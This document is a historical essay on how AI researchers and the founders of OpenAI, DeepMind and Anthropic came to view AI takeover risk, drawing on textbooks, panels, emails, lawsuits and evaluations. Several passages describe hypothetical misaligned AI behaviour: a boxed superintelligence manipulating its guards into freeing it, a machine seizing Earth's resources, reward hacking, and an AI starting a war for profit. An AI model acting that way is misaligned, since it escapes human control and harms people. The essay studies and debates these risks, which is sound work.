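The second edition, in 2003, was more direct. It listed six ethical issues, beginning with lost jobs and ending with the possibility that the success of AI "might mean the end of the human race". Russell and Norvig also wrote that if the effects of AI were more likely to be negative than positive, researchers would have a moral responsibility to redirect their work. Few people in the field seem to have checked whether they met this standard.

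By the third edition, in 2010, the discussion of human extinction ran to three and a half pages, while the other risks got a paragraph or two each. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reproduces much of it. The textbook gave three ways in which an AI system might be more dangerous than ordinary software:

- it might misjudge the state of the world, like a missile defence system that detects an attack that isn't happening;
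- its designers might give it the wrong goal, such as minimising human suffering, which it could achieve by killing everyone;
- it might learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended.

Russell and Norvig thought the last of these the most serious. They quoted Good on the intelligence explosion and repeated Minsky's suggestion that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Newspapers and films had mostly neglected dangers like these, which come from machines pursuing the goals people gave them, but now they were in a book that 1,200 universities used.

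Students who finished the book had therefore heard of the idea, and by 2010 they had seen a decent argument for it. It is unclear how many got that far, since the passage came near the end of a very long textbook. Even Russell was slow to act on his own question. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, he said he could not claim to have thought much about containment and control early on. By 2013, eighteen years after he first published the question, he had become convinced that it was possibly the most important one facing humanity. He also recalled that the people who took it up around 2010 were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers".

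The textbook is still important evidence on whether developers could have ignored the risk entirely. Its first edition came out five years before anyone founded an organisation devoted to the subject, and a pioneer and a roboticist seem to have been the only advocates needed to get the risk included. The longer discussion in 2010 drew more on outsiders, citing 2008 papers by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor who argued that even a chess program could become dangerous in pursuit of its goal.

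### The panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. That year he set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, cited Good and included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The 25 members included Waltz, one of the few people who had published a forecast in the quiet years, and Margaret Boden, the philosopher who had written about Serbelloni.

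The pressure to hold the panel came from outside the field. Horvitz told The New York Times in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that he felt the field would have to make a statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati". He compared some of their ideas to the Rapture, the belief that God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. Nineteen members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Horvitz chose the place partly because biologists had halted some of their experiments and then met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

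The AI researchers saw no need to halt anything. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and drawing attention to more immediate problems. But it also wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely it was.

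Horvitz and Selman wanted scientists to share the reasons for their "overall comfort", but their interim report did not give those reasons. The closest it came was a remark that AI researchers found progress somewhat disappointing. Disappointing progress is a reason to expect human-level machines later, but not to expect that people would control them. The summary also obscured a serious disagreement. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, told the blog Computational Complexity in July 2009 that computers would definitely outthink people eventually, perhaps within a couple of decades. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that later there would be a "chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improved itself.

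The headline in The New York Times suggested nearly the opposite of the panel's conclusion, although the article itself said that the researchers had mostly discounted superintelligence. One member, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, said the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the collection of personal data. The discussion at Serbelloni had also turned mostly to how people would use computers. The panel did have one lasting result, the long-term research programme that Horvitz (2014) traced back to it in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

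About five years after the panel, its other chair, Bart Selman, described how views had changed in slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*. In 2009 the members had seen no great urgency and felt that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. By the time of his talk, he thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. This is the best support for the view that researchers had kept quiet because the risk seemed remote, since the technology had changed more than the arguments. But Selman was giving his impression rather than poll results, and the warnings had also grown louder in the same period.

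### Questions by email, 2011–12

Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, gathered more direct evidence of individual opinions. In 2011 and 2012 he emailed researchers a list of questions about when human-level AI would arrive, how quickly it might improve itself and whether it could cause human extinction. He wrote first to Minsky, who never replied. Others did, and Kruel published their answers in batches. One batch contained answers from four computer scientists with very different views.

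Nils Nilsson of Stanford, who had worked on AI since its early decades, gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2050. He thought it 90% likely that such machines would become vastly superhuman within five years. Yet he gave only a 0.01% chance that badly designed AI would cause human extinction this century. These numbers, which some of Kruel's readers found hard to reconcile, are consistent if Nilsson thought that superhuman workers would have no reason to harm anyone, or that people would take precautions. Still, he wanted safety research to begin immediately and expand as the machines came closer.

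David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina said he had wondered about these questions for a long time and was surprised that others were not more concerned. But he was not worried for now, because the problems of AI seemed so difficult. Hector Levesque, a Canadian researcher, thought rapid self-improvement quite likely and the chance of extinction low. Peter Bentley of University College London thought it more likely that "your pot plant will take over the world". He was talking about a computer that becomes "self aware", as in the movies.

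Plaisted saw the problem but thought it could wait. Bentley's answer supports the claim that researchers had not encountered the best arguments, because he dismissed the rebellious machine of fiction and did not discuss an obedient one with the wrong goal. He did worry that people might rely too much on a stupid AI, which is closer to Wiener's concern. A LessWrong reader complained that none of the respondents in the batch except Nilsson seemed to know Omohundro's version of the argument for instrumental convergence.

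Kruel's interviews cannot show how common each view was. He chose whom to ask, including people who were not AI researchers, and those who found the subject silly had little reason to reply. Some questions were loaded. For example, he defined "badly done" AI as a self-modifying system that was "not provably non-dangerous", which would cover almost any system anyone could build. The audience was also unfriendly, and one respondent remarked, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

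The lack of good published arguments probably explains why researchers were silent in the 1980s better than it explains why they were sceptical in 2009. In 1985 a researcher could have read Good and Wiener, but not McCarthy's private letter, and would have found little else that explained why an obedient machine might seize power. By 2009 Omohundro and Yudkowsky had published their explanations, and the AAAI panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but most of the panel's members remained unconvinced. Either they had not read the newer papers, or the papers did not persuade people who thought such machines were still far away.

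### Moravec, Vinge and the mailing lists

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon, was one of the few established AI researchers who wrote about machines surpassing people while most of the field had set the question aside. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. He thought they would eventually replace us, and he welcomed this because he saw them as humanity's descendants and believed parents should be glad when their children go further than they did. The book kept the idea of AI takeover in circulation, but it gave readers no reason to work on preventing it.

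Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, was more uneasy. In a 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". He called this point the Singularity. He doubted that anyone could prevent it, because the economic and military advantages of better machines were so great that some country would pursue them.

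Vinge also considered keeping a superhuman machine locked up and using it only for advice. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. Over years of its own time, the prisoner could work out helpful advice that would also set it free. This is a good answer to McCarthy's plan for machines that only gave advice, though Vinge probably hadn't seen McCarthy's letter.

The extropians discussed such questions on their mailing list. Most were technology enthusiasts who hoped to live much longer, enhance their minds and settle space, and many looked forward to superintelligence. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson all took part. Members argued in public and at length, so optimistic claims about machines drew objections that seldom appeared in academic journals.

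The circle was small, though it can look bigger. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI. Eighteen came from what he called a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, most of whom wrote on the same mailing lists or corresponded with people who did. Another 23 came from Kruel's interviews. Contractors working with Yudkowsky's institute had assembled the collection, and Muehlhauser, who had run that institute, warned that searching other social networks might have turned up quite different forecasts.

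Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to many more people in April 2000, when *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared that robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines could each spread beyond human control, and he proposed that scientists give up some lines of research. Joy had helped to build the computer industry, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. But he was asking AI researchers to abandon their work because of a danger that most of them thought distant. There is no sign that any of them did, and nine years later Mitchell went to Asilomar thinking that Joy's predictions were far off.

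### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose was to bring about superintelligence sooner. He later said he had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. If that were true, the safest course would be to build one quickly, before people destroyed themselves by other means.

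Over the next few years he concluded that this was a mistake. A machine might understand human morality perfectly and still have no reason to follow it, just as a person can understand the rules of a religion without believing in it. Its designers would have to give it the right goals from the beginning, and nobody knew how. Bostrom's 2012 argument relies partly on the same distinction between intelligence and goals.

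Yudkowsky had founded an organisation to hasten superintelligence, and he turned it into one that warned people about it. Few others in this history gave up as much of their own plans because they believed in the danger. But for years he still hoped that his institute would build a safe superintelligence, which he called Friendly AI, before anyone else built a dangerous one. He also had no academic position to lose, and his new cause gave him work and a following.

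In 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley, and the next year it began holding conferences called the Singularity Summit, with support from the investor Peter Thiel. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the first summit as a coming-out party for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, their first major funder, through the 2010 summit. The conferences attracted donors and an audience, but they probably confirmed the suspicions of AI researchers who had spent years trying to look respectable.

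*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) stated that the institute's new aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion. In 2011 the institute's offices were four apartments in Berkeley. It sold its name and the summit in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the following month. Its largest grant up to April 2020 was $7.7 million over two years, so it must have operated on far less in its first decade.

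### Bostrom and the talk in Phoenix

Bostrom pursued the same worries within a university. He wrote about how soon superintelligence might arrive in a 1998 paper, and in 2002 he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might end. A 2003 paper contains his best-known example, a machine whose main goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that nobody can remove the machine from control. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where a few researchers could work on such questions as part of their jobs.

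Most of these papers appeared in journals and collections that AI researchers had no professional reason to read. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a much larger audience in 2014, and in 2016 AAAI invited him to speak at its annual conference. Conitzer, who was there, thought he was the most controversial speaker in recent memory. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others called for open minds, but Conitzer saw nobody endorse Bostrom's ideas. He assumed that most people were indifferent and went back to work.

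Two members of the 2009 panel responded to Bostrom in Phoenix. Oren Etzioni, who directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drew supportive laughter when he pointed out that the talk contained no data, though he admitted the problem made this unavoidable. Thomas Dietterich, by then president of AAAI, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by talking only about how someone might abuse it.

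Etzioni and Dietterich were applying the standards that had restored their field's reputation. Researchers who had seen two waves of enthusiasm collapse had good reason to demand data and experiments. But those standards work badly for a danger that would appear only after the machine exists, since the decisive experiment would be to build it. Conitzer thought Vardi's comparison was excellent, but he also saw a reason for concern in it. If AI developed in unexpected ways, some of the current fears would turn out to be unfounded, but there would also be dangers that nobody had yet thought of. He had a stake in the question, since he held one of the research grants funded by Elon Musk's $10 million donation the year before.

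## What did the founders of the leading AI companies believe, and did they mean it?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, announced his $10 million donation to safety research in January 2015. That December he co-founded OpenAI, a laboratory that aimed to build the kind of machine he had been warning about. The founders of DeepMind in 2010 and Anthropic in 2021 also started companies to build technology they had warned about. The best evidence of whether they all meant their warnings is what they said in private and before they had anything to sell.

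### DeepMind: a co-founder's answers in 2011

Kruel also emailed his questions to Shane Legg, a computer scientist who had co-founded DeepMind the year before with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018 and even odds by 2028. Kruel asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that if this meant within about a year of human-level AI, he did not know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

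That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but even its low end puts Legg at the third degree of seriousness. He also wanted much more money spent on it, although he thought the main obstacle was cultural. He expected serious study to stay on the fringe until researchers believed that human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes. He worried that large companies or governments might then "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

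Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before building it. Legg saw "a chicken and egg issue", since nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. McCarthy had used a similar argument in 1972 to put off questions of policy. Legg was running a company trying to build such a machine, so for him the argument was also a reason to go ahead.

He was probably not advertising. Kruel introduced him as a researcher on the theory of superintelligent machines and did not mention DeepMind, and many AI researchers in 2011 would have thought less of him for these answers. But some of the forum's readers might have become donors or recruits, and the Singularity Institute had earlier given him a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars.

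In public, Hassabis talked about what AI could do. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes his talk at the Singularity Summit in August 2010 about using neuroscience to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who later contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

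Fear of extinction does not seem to have motivated DeepMind's initial funding. Thiel was not investing for the sake of safety. At the previous year's summit he had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than that robots would rise up. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given heavily to work on AI risk, also invested in DeepMind. But in a forum exchange, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that he joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

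Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. Hodson reports that the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a person familiar with the deal, the agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it, under the control of an Ethics Board. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. The public learned of it only through a leak. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to name the members or confirm that they had ever met, according to a newspaper report reposted by the Oxford Martin School.

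The clause was confidential, so it was useless as publicity, which suggests that the founders meant it. But it also helped them limit their new owner's control over a valuable technology, which they would have wanted whether or not they feared it. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't know whether the board ever stopped anything.

### What Altman wrote before OpenAI existed

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published the first of two blog posts on machine intelligence. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a machine was more likely to wipe people out because it was indifferent to them and pursuing some other goal than because it was evil. This is the argument from instrumental convergence. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he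 had seen on the subject.

Altman's second post called on governments to regulate AI. He wanted a new agency to inspect companies' progress and, beyond a certain point, to require safeguards such as computers disconnected from networks and outside reviews of code. He also wanted public money for groups that complied, especially for safety research. He was not very optimistic that the safeguards would prevent anything except accidents. Muehlhauser, who was running MIRI at the time, read drafts of the posts, as did Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Altman thanked Amodei in particular.

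In June 2015, Altman had no AI company yet, but he was interested in AI as an investor. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reports that he told a conference that month that AI would probably destroy the world, but that "there'll be great companies" before it did. He also said that he had recently invested in a company that did safety research, and that if he were president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to such work. People have quoted the joke about great companies ever since, but he had made the same claim seriously and at length four months earlier.

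By then Altman had also written privately to Musk. In an email of 25 May 2015, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces, he asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and answered "almost definitely not". In that case, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hold its technology in a nonprofit on behalf of the world and "aggressively support all regulation". Fredkin had reached much the same conclusion in the 1970s.

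These emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its purpose. Each side's lawyers had reason to pick the messages that helped them, and OpenAI published its own selection. The May email is also imperfect evidence of belief, because Musk was very rich and had been warning about AI in public since 2014, so anyone who wanted his money for an AI laboratory had reason to write something like it. Altman's blog posts are slightly better evidence, because he published them three months before he proposed the project.

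### The founding emails

Over the rest of 2015, Altman planned in some detail for a dangerous invention. In June he told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Hayden Field, 2026), a list of trial exhibits for The Verge, describes an October email in which Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. In November he planned to write a similar rule into the bylaws and refer to it in employment contracts. But in June he had also suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was running.

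Musk at first hoped to stay in the background, but in November he decided he had to admit his involvement. If he really believed that AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, he wrote, "then action should follow belief." No other founder came so close to stating the difference between the third and fourth degrees of seriousness, although the action Musk had in mind was to build AI himself.

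When OpenAI introduced itself in December, it said much less about danger than its founders had. Its launch statement described human-level AI as something that could benefit society enormously and could damage it as much "if built or used incorrectly", but did not mention extinction or machines taking control. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that distributed Musk's $10 million, reposted the statement. While the founders were drafting it, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wanted it to appeal to researchers. They hoped to hire the kind of researchers who complained two months later about Bostrom's invitation to Phoenix, and warning them about the end of the world would probably have made recruiting harder.

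OpenAI's founders also discussed takeover more frankly among themselves than in public. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents wrote to Musk that giving AI research away might make the world less safe, and pointed him to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander compared sharing the research to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials so that no one country would have a monopoly. He thought OpenAI's founders worried too much about who would own AI and too little about whether anyone could control it.

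Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to become OpenAI's leading scientist, answered the essay in an email to Musk, Altman and Brockman, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Sutskever accepted Alexander's reasoning that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, if only "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

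OpenAI used the ideal of openness, rather than the worry about takeover, to attract recruits. That worry was a private reason to expect the openness to end.

Most of the fear in the emails is that a person would become a dictator by controlling an obedient AI, not that an AI would itself take over. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over turning OpenAI into a business, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk also feared Hassabis might create.

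In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success" because doing so had seemed hubristic. Russell and Norvig had raised nearly the same issue in their textbook 22 years earlier. Sutskever and Brockman compared themselves to experts who dismiss AI safety because "they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". They took some risk in writing this to Musk, the company's main donor, who replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The email is good evidence that they were sincere, but it also shows that they had spent nearly two years trying to build AGI without thinking hard about what would follow.

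When the founders warned about AI, they sometimes meant takeover. According to Fortune (2016), Musk said in a 2016 documentary that the biggest risk was AI doing what people had told it to do, rather than developing "a will of its own". He gave the example of an investment fund whose AI starts a war to make its shares more valuable. Wiener's bottle factory example is similar. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman's list of risks included an AGI that pursues goals "misspecified by its operator", along with malicious people and an economy that grows without improving anyone's life. In January 2018 he told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and urged him to put more effort into the problem of control.

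### Why Anthropic's founders left

Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic. Little from that time is public. In May 2021, Anthropic announced its first funding, a $124 million round led by Tallinn, and spoke of making AI systems more reliable. Like OpenAI's launch statement, the announcement did not mention takeover.

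Amodei later explained why the group had left OpenAI. In a 2023 interview he said they had believed both that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that making them bigger was not enough without work on safety. The following year he denied that they had left because of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. He said it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to pursue your own. The belief that bigger models would be better was also a strong commercial reason to build them. By the time of both interviews, Anthropic was selling a product and competing with OpenAI, so it had an obvious interest in presenting itself as the careful company.

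Amodei's earlier record makes the safety motive more credible. He had read Altman's drafts, and he was the first-named author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how learning systems go wrong. One of its problems was a machine that collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted, much like the machine with the reward button in McCarthy's letter. The paper argued that researchers could study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios. Amodei was therefore working on the control of AI five years before he had a company to promote, and he was presenting it in a form that his colleagues would accept.

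### Company heads who were not worried

Other people who built much the same technology thought the fear was silly, or at least premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google's main deep-learning team and was then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that the problem might arise one day, but thought nobody could do anything useful about it yet. McCarthy would have agreed, but Legg would not have, since he thought the machines might be 17 years away.

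Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was asked in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". That April, a *New York Times* journalist sent Musk's office more of Zuckerberg's remarks, which *OpenAI Email Archives* includes. Zuckerberg had said that machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up", and that disease and violence were much likelier causes of disaster. Like the founders, he had mixed motives. In *Genius Makers*, the reporter Cade Metz writes that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might harm the world.

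Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI would not exist if Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had not called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about a possibly sentient AI. Musk has told this story often, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Others have reported similar remarks by Page, including that superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution". If these reports are right, Page, much like Moravec, thought takeover was possible and did not mind. Page was also, in Hodson's account, the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss.

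Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Microsoft was by then OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft's public position has since changed. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, and it requires models to accept being shut down. Microsoft has not yet used it in training.

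### Is talk of extinction a sales pitch?

In 2023 Ng accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of trying to capture the regulators. The US Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made similar accusations.

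The charge can be true even if nobody is lying. A product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors. The danger also gives engineers a moral reason to choose one employer over another. If governments respond by licensing AI developers, large companies will have an advantage over groups of volunteers, who cannot afford the lawyers. Founders who sincerely fear AI will therefore find that saying so helps their companies, and they will keep saying it for as long as it helps.

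Altman's conduct fits this account well. In December 2015, when DeepMind was trying to outbid OpenAI for staff, he told Musk that his recruits were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. In the 2018 email that mentions everyone dying, Brockman introduced his proposals with "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. That November, with OpenAI well established, he said that he did not think everyone would go extinct and that "it's going to be great". His long September 2024 post about the future of AI does not mention extinction, and the only specific downside it gives is job disruption.

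But the charge doesn't easily explain where the belief came from. Legg gave his answers when they could only have embarrassed him in front of most of his profession. OpenAI's founders removed the subject from the document they had written to attract talent. Sutskever sent his message about a sudden takeoff to three colleagues who had already joined him. If founders had invented the fear to sell AI, we would expect it mainly in their advertisements, but in 2015 it was mostly missing from them.

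Defenders of the founders also point out that the largest technology companies, which could most easily afford licences, have mostly dismissed the risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped" in 2018, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2023 that he had never once worried about the technology. This argument is weaker than it looks, because licensing would hurt Meta, which gives its models away, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI down. Dismissing the risk suits their interests about as well as warning of it suits OpenAI's. Google and Microsoft are harder for the critics to explain, since licensing would have protected both.

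Commercial interest probably explains much of when and how loudly these founders spoke, but it does not explain why they started. The evidence of early belief is strong for Legg, good for Amodei and Musk, and only fair for Altman, because much of his comes from messages to people he wanted something from. Altman may also have changed his mind as the models turned out to be fairly obedient, though the change was convenient for him.

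### What they gave up

A person can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still do nothing about it, as the pioneers did, or build it as fast as possible. Altman thought that somebody would build it anyway and that it had better be somebody careful. His argument may be right, but anyone can use it, and each person who acts on it adds another competitor. Musk helped to start OpenAI because he did not trust DeepMind. Amodei started Anthropic because he wanted to do things differently from OpenAI. In 2023 Musk founded a third rival, xAI. Founding a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how seriously its founder took the danger, and a better test is what the laboratory gave up once it was running.

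OpenAI's first employees gave up money to work on AGI in a nonprofit, but very little of their work was on keeping AGI under control. They were initially offered $175,000 a year, which the company raised by $100,000 the day after the launch. One of them had a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million. In July 2017, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI", and nothing on the list was about safety. The items were the best results every year, eight times as many processors, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

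OpenAI's leaders seem to have thought the safety problem would be easy. In the same email, Sutskever promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples, slightly altered images that fool a computer, by the end of August. Six months later, Brockman believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. In July 2023, five and a half years after that, OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI or prevent it from "going rogue". It promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team that would look for a way to do so. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders, including Sutskever, had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team. People who knew the team's work said it never received the computing power.

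OpenAI's founders thought takeover likely enough to matter, wrote plans for it and made promises, but they have mostly kept only the promises that did not slow them down. In court in 2026, Altman defended the move to a for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose because it found that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported.

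Musk has warned about takeover for longer and more loudly than any other founder, and he has spent his own money on it. He donated $10 million to safety research, which puts him at the fourth degree in 2015. This was an enormous sum for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each. He also gave OpenAI almost $45 million, by OpenAI's count, although he had promised to cover whatever others did not of a $1 billion commitment. Since then he has held back payments to OpenAI during a dispute over who would control it, and founded a for-profit company, xAI, to race it. But in 2024 he supported Senate Bill 1047, a California proposal that would have made xAI write and follow safety plans.

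OpenAI opposed that bill, although Altman had promised in 2015 to support all regulation. Google and Meta opposed it too. The bill applied only to developers of the most expensive models, and would have let the state sue them if they caused a catastrophe. OpenAI said such rules should be federal, which is at least consistent with the national agency in Altman's second post. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Ordinary self-interest is enough to explain OpenAI's opposition. Regulatory capture explains it poorly, since the company was rejecting regulation that would have spared its small rivals.

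DeepMind's founders reached the fourth degree in 2014, when they spent some of their bargaining power on the Ethics Board. Later sacrifices of that kind are hard to find. Google and DeepMind went on to discuss giving the laboratory more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team. Hassabis, who runs one of the leading laboratories, still warns in public. At a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) event he worried about a "race to the bottom" among those laboratories and asked for "smart regulation".

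Meta and Microsoft are lower on the scale. Zuckerberg had heard of takeover and dismissed it in 2016, which is the first degree. He later claimed only that nothing the field would build in the next year came close to an existential risk. Microsoft's draft code suggests that the company now thinks loss of control is possible, and perhaps likely enough to matter. But no model has yet trained on the draft, and Microsoft has given up almost nothing for it.

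Anthropic has the best claim to the fourth degree, because it delayed a product. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the market. Anthropic released Claude the following March. The delay was a sacrifice, though it lasted less than a year and Anthropic has not repeated it on that scale.

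Critics ask whether sacrifices of this size match what Anthropic's founders say they believe. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, notes that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10–25%, yet told Congress that AI models were like cars or airplanes, useful machines that can be lethal if people design them badly. It also accuses Anthropic of changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them. Yudkowsky and Soares think no company can build superintelligence safely with current methods, so no laboratory could satisfy them. Even so, the comparison with airplanes is hard to defend, because nobody would board one with a 10% chance of crashing.

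Anthropic's lobbying has also been milder than its warnings. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent risk of catastrophe, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals of their own, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

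The most searching outside test of Anthropic's conduct so far came from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. In October 2026 it reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Anthropic did let METR see those examples and publish its verdict.

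## How far has the concern spread since 2012?

The founders who believed in AI takeover were a tiny share of the people who work on AI. After Michie's poll of 1972, nobody seems to have surveyed a broad group of researchers about the danger until 2012. Since then, researchers' answers have changed much less than what they and others say in public.

### Polls of researchers, 2012 to 2019

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked each person to suppose that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, respondents gave this outcome 18% on average, and another 13% to effects that were bad on balance.

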